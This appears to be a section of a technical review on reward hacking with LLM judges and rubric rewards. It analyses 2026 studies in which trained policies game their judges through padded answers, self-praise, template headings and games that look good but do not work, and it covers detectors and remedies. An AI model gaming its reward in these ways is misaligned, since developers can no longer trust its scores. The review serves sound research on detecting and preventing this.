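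This defence needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work. Arena-Hard gives some idea of how the defence might carry over to them, because its instructions for hard prompts already have GPT-4.1 write its own answer first. The policy trained on the pairwise judge still scored 86.2% on that benchmark. Two good essays can be completely different, so the judge can't simply check the policy's text against its own answer. It still has to decide how good the text is, and the text can still mislead it.

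Another possible defence is to keep training the judge alongside the policy. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge to estimate whether an answer came from a collection of good reference answers, and rewards the policy when its answers pass as reference answers. Unlike a fixed judge, this one can learn to recognise a trick once the policy starts to use it. On abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grants, the trained policy was better than strong frontier models at fooling both LLM judges and human experts. The experts' judgements make this result more convincing than a gold judge's ratings alone would, but an abstract can pass for a real one without proposing good research.

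## Rubric rewards that rise while overall quality falls

A rubric replaces one overall judgment with many narrow ones, which should make it harder for a policy to get an undeserved high score from a judge. Weng et al. and Zhang et al. both trained policies on rubric rewards. Three other studies from 2026 followed such training for longer, and all three include runs in which the reward kept rising after a separate measure of quality had stalled or begun to fall.

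### How a rubric becomes a reward

As in Zhang and colleagues' study, an LLM judge marks each of a prompt's weighted criteria as met or not. Most criteria describe something the answer should contain, but some describe faults and carry negative weights. Ignoring the signs of the weights,

reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight.

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric has three criteria: the temperature at which to call a doctor (weight 5), three warning signs (weight 3) and advice on fluids (weight 2). An answer that covers the temperature and the fluids but lists only two warning signs should get 0.7. If the judge wrongly marks the warning signs criterion as met, the answer gets 1.0 because of the judge's error. If the answer also recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, even a perfect judge would still give it 0.7, because the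 rubric is missing a criterion for doses.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call the first verifier failure and the second a rubric-design limitation. The verifier is the judge that marks the criteria during training.

### Criteria that stronger judges reject

The group, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which was the gold judge in Liu and colleagues' study of reasoning judges.

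A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three different developers, then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics. A criterion counted as met only if all three models marked it as met. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected.

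| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% | 95–97% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% | 96–97% |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% | n/a |
| New credits rejected by the whole panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% | n/a |
| Macro-F1 against medical experts | 76.3 | 80.2 | 79.7–80.9 |
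| Macro-F1 against science experts | 74.5 | 80.1 | 79.4–81.3 |

(Each panel member's agreement is with the other two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met".)

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept climbing. So early training did produce answers that met more of the rubric. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with its own rubrics, also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. That drop erased about a fifth of the gain, though the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.316 and stayed there.

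The rising share of rejected credits is harder to interpret, because it could rise without any increase in wrong credits. For example, if the policy was running out of real improvements, right credits could fall from 61 to 21 per interval while wrong ones stayed at 39, and the share would still go from 39% to 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues say, however, that training produced more of these errors, and they found the same rise of about 25 points with medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

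GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in all 53,447 rejected credits from the four main runs. In 36%, the answer met only some parts of a criterion, even though the judges' instructions said to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part. In 35%, the training judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related topic or idea in place of the exact claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many of these errors as GPT-4o-mini, but in nearly the same proportions.

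Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, agreed with them as well as the panel members did. The experts' marks therefore give no general reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree, and some of the 15–28% of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it agreed with the experts less often. But the experts marked only answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and none by the trained policies.

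### Better by the rubric, worse overall

To look for gaps in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 prompts. The same three panel models judged the answers once with the rubric and once without it. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts:

| | Without the rubric, original better | Without the rubric, trained better |
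|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, original better | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric, trained better | 304 | 69 |

With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 86% of these prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 82%. (The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, presumably because it treats ties differently.)

The judges also gave marks from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00. The overall mark dropped by about a point, and by more than twice as much when GPT-4o-mini had been the training judge. A better judge therefore reduced the decline but did not prevent it in any of the four runs.

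Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They used an LLM to classify nearly 13,000 criteria. Of the total weight, 90.2% rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers made up 8% of the weight but accounted for about a fifth of the total gain.

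The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers to a given prompt that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). So the extra errors seem to come from the answers containing more claims overall.

The study didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties, so it doesn't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline. On HealthBench prompts, the same policy's overall mark fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which faults carry 22.5% of the weight. But the judges who gave that mark didn't see a rubric, and the policy hadn't trained on HealthBench's rubrics. A simpler explanation is that answers grew by a factor of 1.7 on those prompts, less than on the others.

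### What the panel can establish without people

No person rated the trained policies' answers in this study. This weakness is tolerable when checking for verifier failure, because whether an answer lists three warning signs, for example, is a narrow question. When three models from different developers all reject a criterion that the training judge credited, that is decent evidence that the judge was too lenient. However, the panel is strict because it credits a criterion only if all three models agree, so part of the gap between its score and the training reward would exist even without reward hacking. The change in that gap during training is therefore more informative than its size.

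The verdict on overall quality depends much more on what the judges were told. Although Mahmoud and colleagues call these judges rubric-free, their prompt listed completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety as criteria. The judges were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, so they were in effect using a short general rubric that penalised padding. The panel's verdict therefore shows that the trained policy loses by a second reasonable standard, but not which standard is closer to what patients or doctors want. In the PrefBERT study, people marked down overlong answers, which makes the panel's verdict plausible.

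Hossain and colleagues also found that judges from different developers share many errors, so a high panel score could mean that the policy produces text that every judge on the panel overrates. A falling panel score is stronger evidence, because it shows that text the training judge rewards is earning less credit from the panel.

### A warning sign from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a measure that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalisation gap. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't:

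1. The policy receives a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The same policy calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token.
3. It repeats the calculation for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. The gap is the second figure minus the first, averaged over 300 prompts.

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3, which means each token is typically about 26% less probable without the rubric. A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could read the rubric.

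The answers written with the rubric in view are a good target. In medicine, the panel scored the untrained model's at 0.75, about twice the best score the GPT-4o-mini policy reached without seeing the rubric. Their quality stayed high throughout training, so a narrowing gap between them and the policy's ordinary answers means the ordinary answers are moving towards good ones.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. In the medical GPT-4o-mini runs at three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. The gap was an accurate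 signal, but by this measure using it would have made little difference.

The self-internalisation gap also can't detect what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, which correctly showed that the policy was learning to follow the rubric. But when the judges worked without the rubric, they preferred the original model to that policy on 82% of prompts.

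### Planting a bias and watching hacking begin

In these runs, nobody knows exactly when hacking started or which weakness the policy found first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge marks the answer against its rubric, which gives a clean score between 0 and 1. A second judge checks for one arbitrary feature, and the policy trains on

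reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues planted each one in two kinds of task, medical questions from HealthBench and general instruction following, which made eight runs. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3.5-27B did all the judging.

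Hacking began in six of the eight runs. The onset is the first step at which the reward exceeds the clean score by a set margin and the feature is common among top-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result, with the full range to show the uncertainty:

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset, in steps (range) | Detector's estimate |
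|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in successful answers. Hacking generally began sooner in runs with a higher ratio, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the successful answers that contained it. With only six runs, the correlation (Spearman's rho = −0.83) falls just short of significance. Wang and colleagues suggest that hacking did not occur in two runs because the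 feature was too rare in the policy's answers. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes and the judge rewards.

The onset marks when the policy adopts the planted feature, which may not be when its answers get worse. By construction, the reward exceeds the clean score by half the share of answers with the feature, so the margins of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16–24% of answers. In separate tests on an instruction-following benchmark, the three hacked policies scored between 23.7 and 27.3, compared with 31.7 for the untrained model and 33.3 for a policy trained without a planted bias. On HealthBench, only the policy that praised itself scored below the untrained model. The other two improved slightly, though less than with the clean judge.

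Wang and colleagues then built a detector, an LLM agent that reads the training log and estimates when hacking began. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonus. It can compare early answers with late ones, guess what the shortcut is, and run code to count how often that shortcut appears. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the fixed-layout run, where the estimate still fell within the range. The same language model working as a general coding agent was off by 33 steps on average, and a simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed points missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

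Each run of the detector cost about five cents. But Wang and colleagues tested it only on the six runs where hacking had occurred, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It also sometimes misidentified the cause. In the medical run with planted words, it cited the planted phrase as evidence but gave growing length as the cause. Real judges have many overlapping biases, and Wang and colleagues leave such mixtures to later work.

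All the human raters in this study were authors. Two scored answers from 24 training steps using the clean judge's rubrics, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale. Five labelled how visible the planted feature was in 120 answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90. These ratings are good evidence that the feature spread as described, but they aren't an independent check on the quality of the answers.

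### Why a widening gap is evidence

Ordinary training has no clean score to compare with the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a stronger judge instead. They trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the policy's answers to other prompts, taken from HealthBench's hard set and ResearchQA, a science benchmark. The group didn't train on the gold judge because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

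The researchers tracked the overclaim fraction, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the gold judge rejects, and the gap between the two judges' scores. They draw no conclusion from the size of the gap, because one judge may simply be more generous than the other. If that difference is always 10 points, the gap is 10 points both before and after training, whatever the policy has learned, so a fixed bias can't explain a gap that grows.

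A fixed error rate can, however. Suppose the gold judge is right and the training judge wrongly credits 30% of unmet criteria. If an answer really meets a share q of the criteria, the training judge's score is

q + 0.3 × (1 − q).

When q falls from 0.5 to 0.3, this score falls from 0.65 to 0.51 and the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.21, even though the judge is no more lenient. With fixed error rates like these, the two scores still move in the same direction, so movement in opposite directions is stronger evidence of hacking than a growing gap. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to 44.

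Yang and colleagues acknowledge that two scores can also move apart if the gold judge's errors change as the policy's style changes. They point to the answers themselves, which late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. In the science run, every late answer reached the length limit, as did the GRM policy's answers in the PrefBERT study.

### How much dropping criteria helps

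The proposed remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The selection changes the next time the prompt comes up. A template that satisfies "well organised" is rewarded for it only when that criterion is in use. The change needs no extra calls to the judge.

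These are the average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, with the best score of the ordinary run for comparison:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best score without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
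| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The overclaim fraction also fell, from 37.3% to 29.5% in the 8B science run with half the criteria dropped. But in every row, stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have given a higher score than continuing to train with dropout. A developer who can regularly check the run with a gold judge is probably better off stopping early, and dropout is more useful to one who can't.

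The medical gains may also be noise. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these dropout runs, the 4B medical policy with 50% dropped. The repeat scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than training without dropout. The science gains at 8B are more convincing because they are about twice as large as this 3.1-point difference between runs.

The same repeat run affects the evidence for block dropout, a variant that removes similarly worded criteria together. The reasoning behind the variant is sound. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time when removed independently, but 50% of the time when removed as a block. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical policy, where the comparison uses the ordinary run that scored 23.1. Both block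 runs (25.1 and 25.9) scored slightly lower than the earlier ordinary run (26.2).

No human raters scored answers in this study. The gold judge also used rubrics throughout, so we can't tell from its scores whether dropout prevents the loss of overall quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

### Changing what the rubric rewards

Random removal can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses this more directly with a reward for content that is necessary and factually correct, rather than for how much of the rubric an answer covers. An LLM judge working without a rubric scored the resulting answers on the same five qualities and scale that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Conciseness was 2.64 points higher than with a coverage reward, relevance was 1.30 higher and factual correctness 0.76 higher, while completeness was almost unchanged. This supports the idea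 that rewarding coverage was a cause of the decline, although a model again judged the improvement.

The way a rubric's marks are added up also matters. Suppose a rubric has one critical criterion with weight 5 and ten minor ones with weight 1. An answer that meets only the minor criteria gets 0.67, while one that meets the critical criterion and four minor ones gets 0.60. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that policies learn to make this trade, until their answers are less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physician-written criteria not used in training. It proposes grouping criteria into dimensions that an answer must satisfy jointly. In medicine and dialogue, changing only how the marks combine affected the decline in quality, but in science the wording of the criteria also mattered.

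Other groups rewrite the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of them. The wording can matter a lot even without training. In *C2* (2026), a Qwen3 judge picked the preferred answer 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. However, GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the sorting explains some of that difference.

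## Checking and correcting a judge against people before training

In the rubric studies, researchers found the judges' faults after policies had exploited them in training. A developer would rather find such faults before training, by comparing the judge's assessments with people's on existing texts, and then correct them by changing the judge's prompt or criteria. Four groups have tried a version of this, for teaching web pages, citations in a research report, medical answers and sections of academic papers. Two of them then trained a policy.

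### Agreement pooled over prompts

*CogEvol* (Tu, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a course brief into slides or an interactive web page, such as a simulation or a game. A typical page is about 9,000 tokens of code. During training, a browser runs each page, and a language model that can read images scores it for visual quality and content. Other parts of the reward check the layout on small screens and operate the page's controls to test whether the page responds.

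The judge's original prompts produced inflated scores. On 500 pages written by a 27-billion-parameter model, the average score for scientific correctness was 4.88 out of 5, and 91% of pages got full marks. The team rewrote the prompts to describe what each score should look like. The average then fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got full marks.

Lower scores aren't better in themselves, so the team compared both versions with human ratings of 128 pages, each from 0 to 5. Pearson's correlation, unlike Spearman's, uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks:

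| | Original prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Visual and content scores only, Spearman | 0.672 | 0.741 |
| Visual and content scores only, Pearson | 0.609 | 0.715 |
| Full reward, Spearman | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Full reward, Pearson | 0.620 | 0.675 |

All four figures rose, but the true improvement may be smaller. With 128 pages, the 95% interval around 0.749 runs from about 0.66 to 0.82, even if we treat every page as independent. The team also used this measure to choose between candidate prompts, which favours a prompt that happens to fit these ratings. The ratings seem to come from one person, so there is no agreement between human raters to compare the figures with.

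A bigger problem is that the sample mixes pages from two models, one small and weak, the other large and strong. Each model made eight attempts at each of eight prompts. Tu and colleagues report correlations over all 128 pages but none within prompts. Suppose a reward reflected only which model wrote a page. It would rank the stronger model's 64 pages above the weaker model's 64, in random order within each half. If the rater also ranked all of the stronger model's pages above the weaker model's, Spearman's rho would be about 0.75.

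Real ratings surely overlap more than that, so the CogEvol reward probably does more than identify the stronger model. But much of its 0.749 could come from a difference that GRPO never uses, because GRPO in this project compares eight pages that one policy wrote for one prompt. The rated sample contains 16 such groups, so the team could have calculated the correlation within each group and averaged the results.

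Noise in the judge would probably lower that figure. The judge scored 500 pages written by the smaller model three times each, and it gave the same score for scientific correctness all three times on only 56% of them. A page's highest and lowest scores differed by 0.55 points on average. The ranking of similar pages would therefore depend partly on chance.

### When a constant difference matters

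On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 over the rated pages and the human ratings averaged 0.25. If the reward were 0.29 too high on every page, GRPO would cancel the difference.

The difference would matter to a developer who keeps only pages above a fixed score or compares scores from two versions of a reward. Tu and colleagues rescore all their earlier models whenever the reward changes, because one stricter version had lowered scores by about 25 points out of 100. Generous scoring also does harm when it pushes scores up against the top of the scale, as happened with the original prompts.

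A less obvious case is a reward with a fixed zero. CogEvol's reward gives 0 to any page that fails a basic test, such as a page whose controls do nothing. Here are four pages, one of them dead, scored by a stricter judge and by a more generous one:

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | −1.65, 0.11, 0.55, 0.99 |
| 0, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | −1.71, 0.36, 0.57, 0.78 |

The generous judge adds 0.30 to every working page but leaves the dead page at 0. The best working page's lead over the worst working page shrinks from 0.88 to 0.42. The policy still learns to avoid dead pages, but learns less about how to improve working ones.

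The reward gave a zero to 18 of the 128 rated pages. The human rater gave some credit to 13 of these, but the rater's average for the group was only 0.32 out of 5, or 0.06 on the common scale, so the rater also thought these pages were nearly worthless. The disagreement on these pages is therefore no larger than the general one, although Tu and colleagues describe it as larger.

The reward and the rater differ more in the gap between their scores for dead and working pages. If the 0.54 average includes the zeros, the other 110 pages averaged about 0.63 from the reward and 0.28 from the rater. The gap was then 0.63 for the reward and 0.22 for the rater. This would help explain why, with the new prompts, the extra checks slightly raised the rank correlation but lowered Pearson's correlation from 0.715 to 0.675.

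### Similar F1, different rewards

When a judge answers only yes or no, each error is either a wrong yes or a wrong no. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight LLM judges on a long report covering 25 topics, after deliberately altering about 60% of its claims. One altered claim calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. For each of 624 citations, the judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which makes 1,248 decisions.

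Six language models proposed which labels were correct, and a human reviewer checked all of them, most closely the 378 decisions on which the models had disagreed. Any errors that all six models shared would be among the other 870 decisions, which the reviewer had less reason to check carefully.

The main measure was F1. If TP is the number of good citations the judge accepts, FP the number of bad ones it accepts, and FN the number of good ones it rejects, then

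F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

FP and FN count equally here, so the score doesn't show which error a judge tends to make. On factual support, 115 citations were good and 509 were bad. The sampling error is too large to separate these two judges by F1:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Good citations rejected (false negatives) | 21 of 115 (18%) | 54 of 115 (47%) |
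| Bad citations accepted (false positives) | 71 of 509 (14%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |
| Share of all citations accepted | 26% | 12% |
| Drift from the correct share, 18% | +8 points | −7 points |

(The counts follow from the published F1 scores and false-negative rates, and they also reproduce the published values of Cohen's kappa.)

Suppose a policy earns a point for each citation the judge accepts and loses a point for each one it rejects. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, a good citation earns 0.63 points on average and a bad one loses 0.72. With GPT-OSS-120B, a bad citation loses 0.95 but a good one earns only 0.06, so a policy trained with this judge might learn to leave citations out. GPT-5.4-mini rewards good citations more, but it also accepts more bad ones, which training could then make more common.

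Drift helps spot a strict or lenient judge, but it can hide errors that cancel out. A judge that accepts 50 bad citations and rejects 50 good ones has no drift, so a developer needs both error rates.

Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem on factual support is that judges reject good citations. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini accepted more than three times as many bad citations as it rejected good ones. Altered claims probably don't account for most of the bad citations it accepted, because the judges caught about 86% or more of every type of alteration. Roughly 40% of the claims were unaltered, yet only 18% of citations deserved to pass, so many unaltered claims also had sources that didn't support them.

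All eight judges were too strict about relevance. They accepted between 43% and 72% of the sources, although 79% were relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest. Its published scores imply that it accepted only one irrelevant source but rejected 228 of the 495 relevant ones.

The disagreements about relevance were partly due to the prompt. It asked whether the source provided "supporting information for the claims", so a judge could reasonably reject a page that was on topic but contradicted the claim. Most of the disagreements came from this overlap between relevance and support. Rewriting one line of the prompt might fix the problem, although Leung and colleagues didn't test a new version. Using a more expensive judge would not reliably have fixed it, since GPT-5-mini was the most accurate on relevance and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6.

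### Physicians as the standard

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 marking each criterion as met or not. OpenAI also had physicians mark some criteria to check GPT-4.1's marks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and so did the physicians' agreement with each other.

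Borgohain and Mariathas then reanalysed the physicians' marks, 60,896 in total, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer and one criterion. Most cases have two marks, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, which puts kappa at only about 0.37. On this data, a grader can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still be unreliable on individual criteria.

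Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 points. So a developer can't fix these labels by adjusting for how lenient each physician is.

The wording of the conversation mattered more. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high for prompts that lacked context or were ambiguous as for prompts with no uncertainty, but they were no higher than normal when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Fuller prompts might therefore produce more consistent labels, but the gain would be small, because missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation.

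The validation is also narrower than HealthBench itself. Physicians marked 34 general criteria, while the benchmark relies heavily on criteria written for a single conversation. OpenAI checked GPT-4.1, but other groups often use a different grader. *MedPsy* (2026) used three graders on the same medical models. CompassJudger-2-32B gave the highest scores throughout and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest, so a score from one grader isn't comparable with a published score from another. However, the graders ranked the models in almost the same order.

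The criteria can also be wrong for a new audience. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) worked with physicians to adapt 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. In one conversation about cough syrup, substituting the Japanese product's name would have led the grader to penalise an accurate statement about its ingredients. They graded 18 models with the adapted criteria and with plain translations. The two model rankings were similar (Kendall's tau was 0.82), but the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone.

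Two Japanese physicians, working independently, agreed on 75.6% of 911 marks. Their raw agreement was slightly lower than in OpenAI's data, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51, because "met" and "not met" were more evenly balanced.

### Refitting rubrics to expert writing

Physicians' marks are expensive. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) corrected a judge without collecting new ratings by using the large body of writing that experts have already published. They removed one section from an academic paper, had a language model write a replacement of about the same length, and had a judge compare it with the original. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges.

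When asked only which section was better, the judges chose the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing. When they used a rubric generated for each paper, they scored the model's section higher every time. A policy trained on either kind of judgment would learn to write less like the experts.

The group, mostly at Meta, then refitted the rubrics:

1. A prompt tells a language model how to write a rubric for the missing section.
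2. A judge uses the rubric to score the original section and the model's version. The gap is the original's score minus the model's.
3. A second language model reads the prompt, the gap and the cases where the prompt failed, and rewrites the prompt to widen the gap.
4. After several rounds, the group keeps the best prompt.

They fitted the prompt on eight papers and tested it on five others, using four sections from each paper. On the held-out papers, the gap rose from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. The experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

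The peak is the best of several attempts on only 20 sections, so it probably overstates how well the method works. In another test, the held-out gap was +1.35 with the same judge and +1.79 with GPT-5.6, a judge from a different developer. The improvement was smaller in that test, but it appeared with both judges.

The original rubrics were long lists of facts from the paper. They rewarded a section that summarised the whole paper and penalised the expert for leaving things out. The refitted rubrics reward choosing what belongs in the section and saying it briefly. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards coverage in their medical rubrics, but only after training a policy on them.

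All of this assumes that the expert's section is better, but no reader compared the pairs used for fitting. The label comes from who wrote the text, as in the Synthetic Mirror part of the WQRM benchmark, so a rubric could produce a wide gap just by recognising AI writing. Li, Jin and colleagues told the model that rewrites the prompt to look for real differences in quality rather than superficial signs, but the instruction can't guarantee that it does.

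They did find some evidence that the rubrics measure quality. They grouped papers by how well people had written them and compared each group with GPT-5.6's versions. The human versions scored higher by 1.39 for the best-written papers, 0.95 for the middle group and 0.37 for the worst. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, the three gaps should be about equal. But since even the worst-written papers outscored GPT-5.6's versions, either their sections were still better than GPT-5.6's, or the rubrics give some credit just for being written by a human. Blind readers could settle this by comparing a modest number of pairs.

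The refitted rubrics also depend on a capable judge. The group made similar rubrics for continuing stories and for writing Wikipedia sections. The stronger judges preferred the human text, but Qwen3.5-27B still scored the model's text higher, by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia sections. A developer therefore has to check the rubrics with the judge that will provide the reward.

### Training on the corrected judges

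The checks differ in what people contributed, whose texts they covered and what happened next:

| | What people supplied | Whose texts | Policy trained as part of the study | People rated the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogEvol | Ratings of 128 pages | Two models, one weak and one strong | Yes | Yes, in small internal tests |
| Citation verifier | Reviewed labels for 1,248 decisions | One report with planted errors | No | No |
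| HealthBench grader | 60,896 marks by physicians | Language models answering medical questions | No | No |
| Expert-aligned rubrics | Published writing | Experts and language models | Yes | Yes, in 38 comparisons by the authors |

CogEvol's history shows that checking a reward on fixed answers can reveal little about training. An earlier version of its reward scored how pages looked but didn't test their controls. The policy trained on it produced games that looked good but didn't work. That policy scored 18.8 out of 100 on games under the later reward, which tests the controls. A policy trained on the later reward scored 57.6, though a policy should do well on the reward it was trained on.

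Human testing gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The team found 6 of 24 pages unusable in a build that used the earlier reward and 3 of 30 in the new build. The prompts differed between the two rounds, and chance could easily explain a difference this small. All eight games in the second round were playable.

The 128 human ratings would barely have distinguished a reward based only on the visual and content scores from one that also included the test of the controls and the other checks. With the new prompts, the first had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the rater, and the second 0.749. Before training, broken pages presumably tended to look poor as well, so a judge of appearance ranked them low without checking whether they worked. Training on appearance then produced pages that looked good but were still broken.

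The expert-aligned rubrics weakened under training too. Li, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO in two rounds, refitting the rubrics against the current policy before each one. They then fitted a final set for testing only. GPT-5.6 scored the results, on a scale where the expert's section gets 10:

| | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Test rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
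| After round 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After round 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After round 1, the policy scored higher than the experts on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the test rubrics hadn't changed. In round 2, the policy trained on both earlier sets, and its test score rose to the same level as Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the other models also scored above the experts on the round 2 rubrics. These rubrics reflected the faults in one policy's writing rather than a general standard of expert writing.

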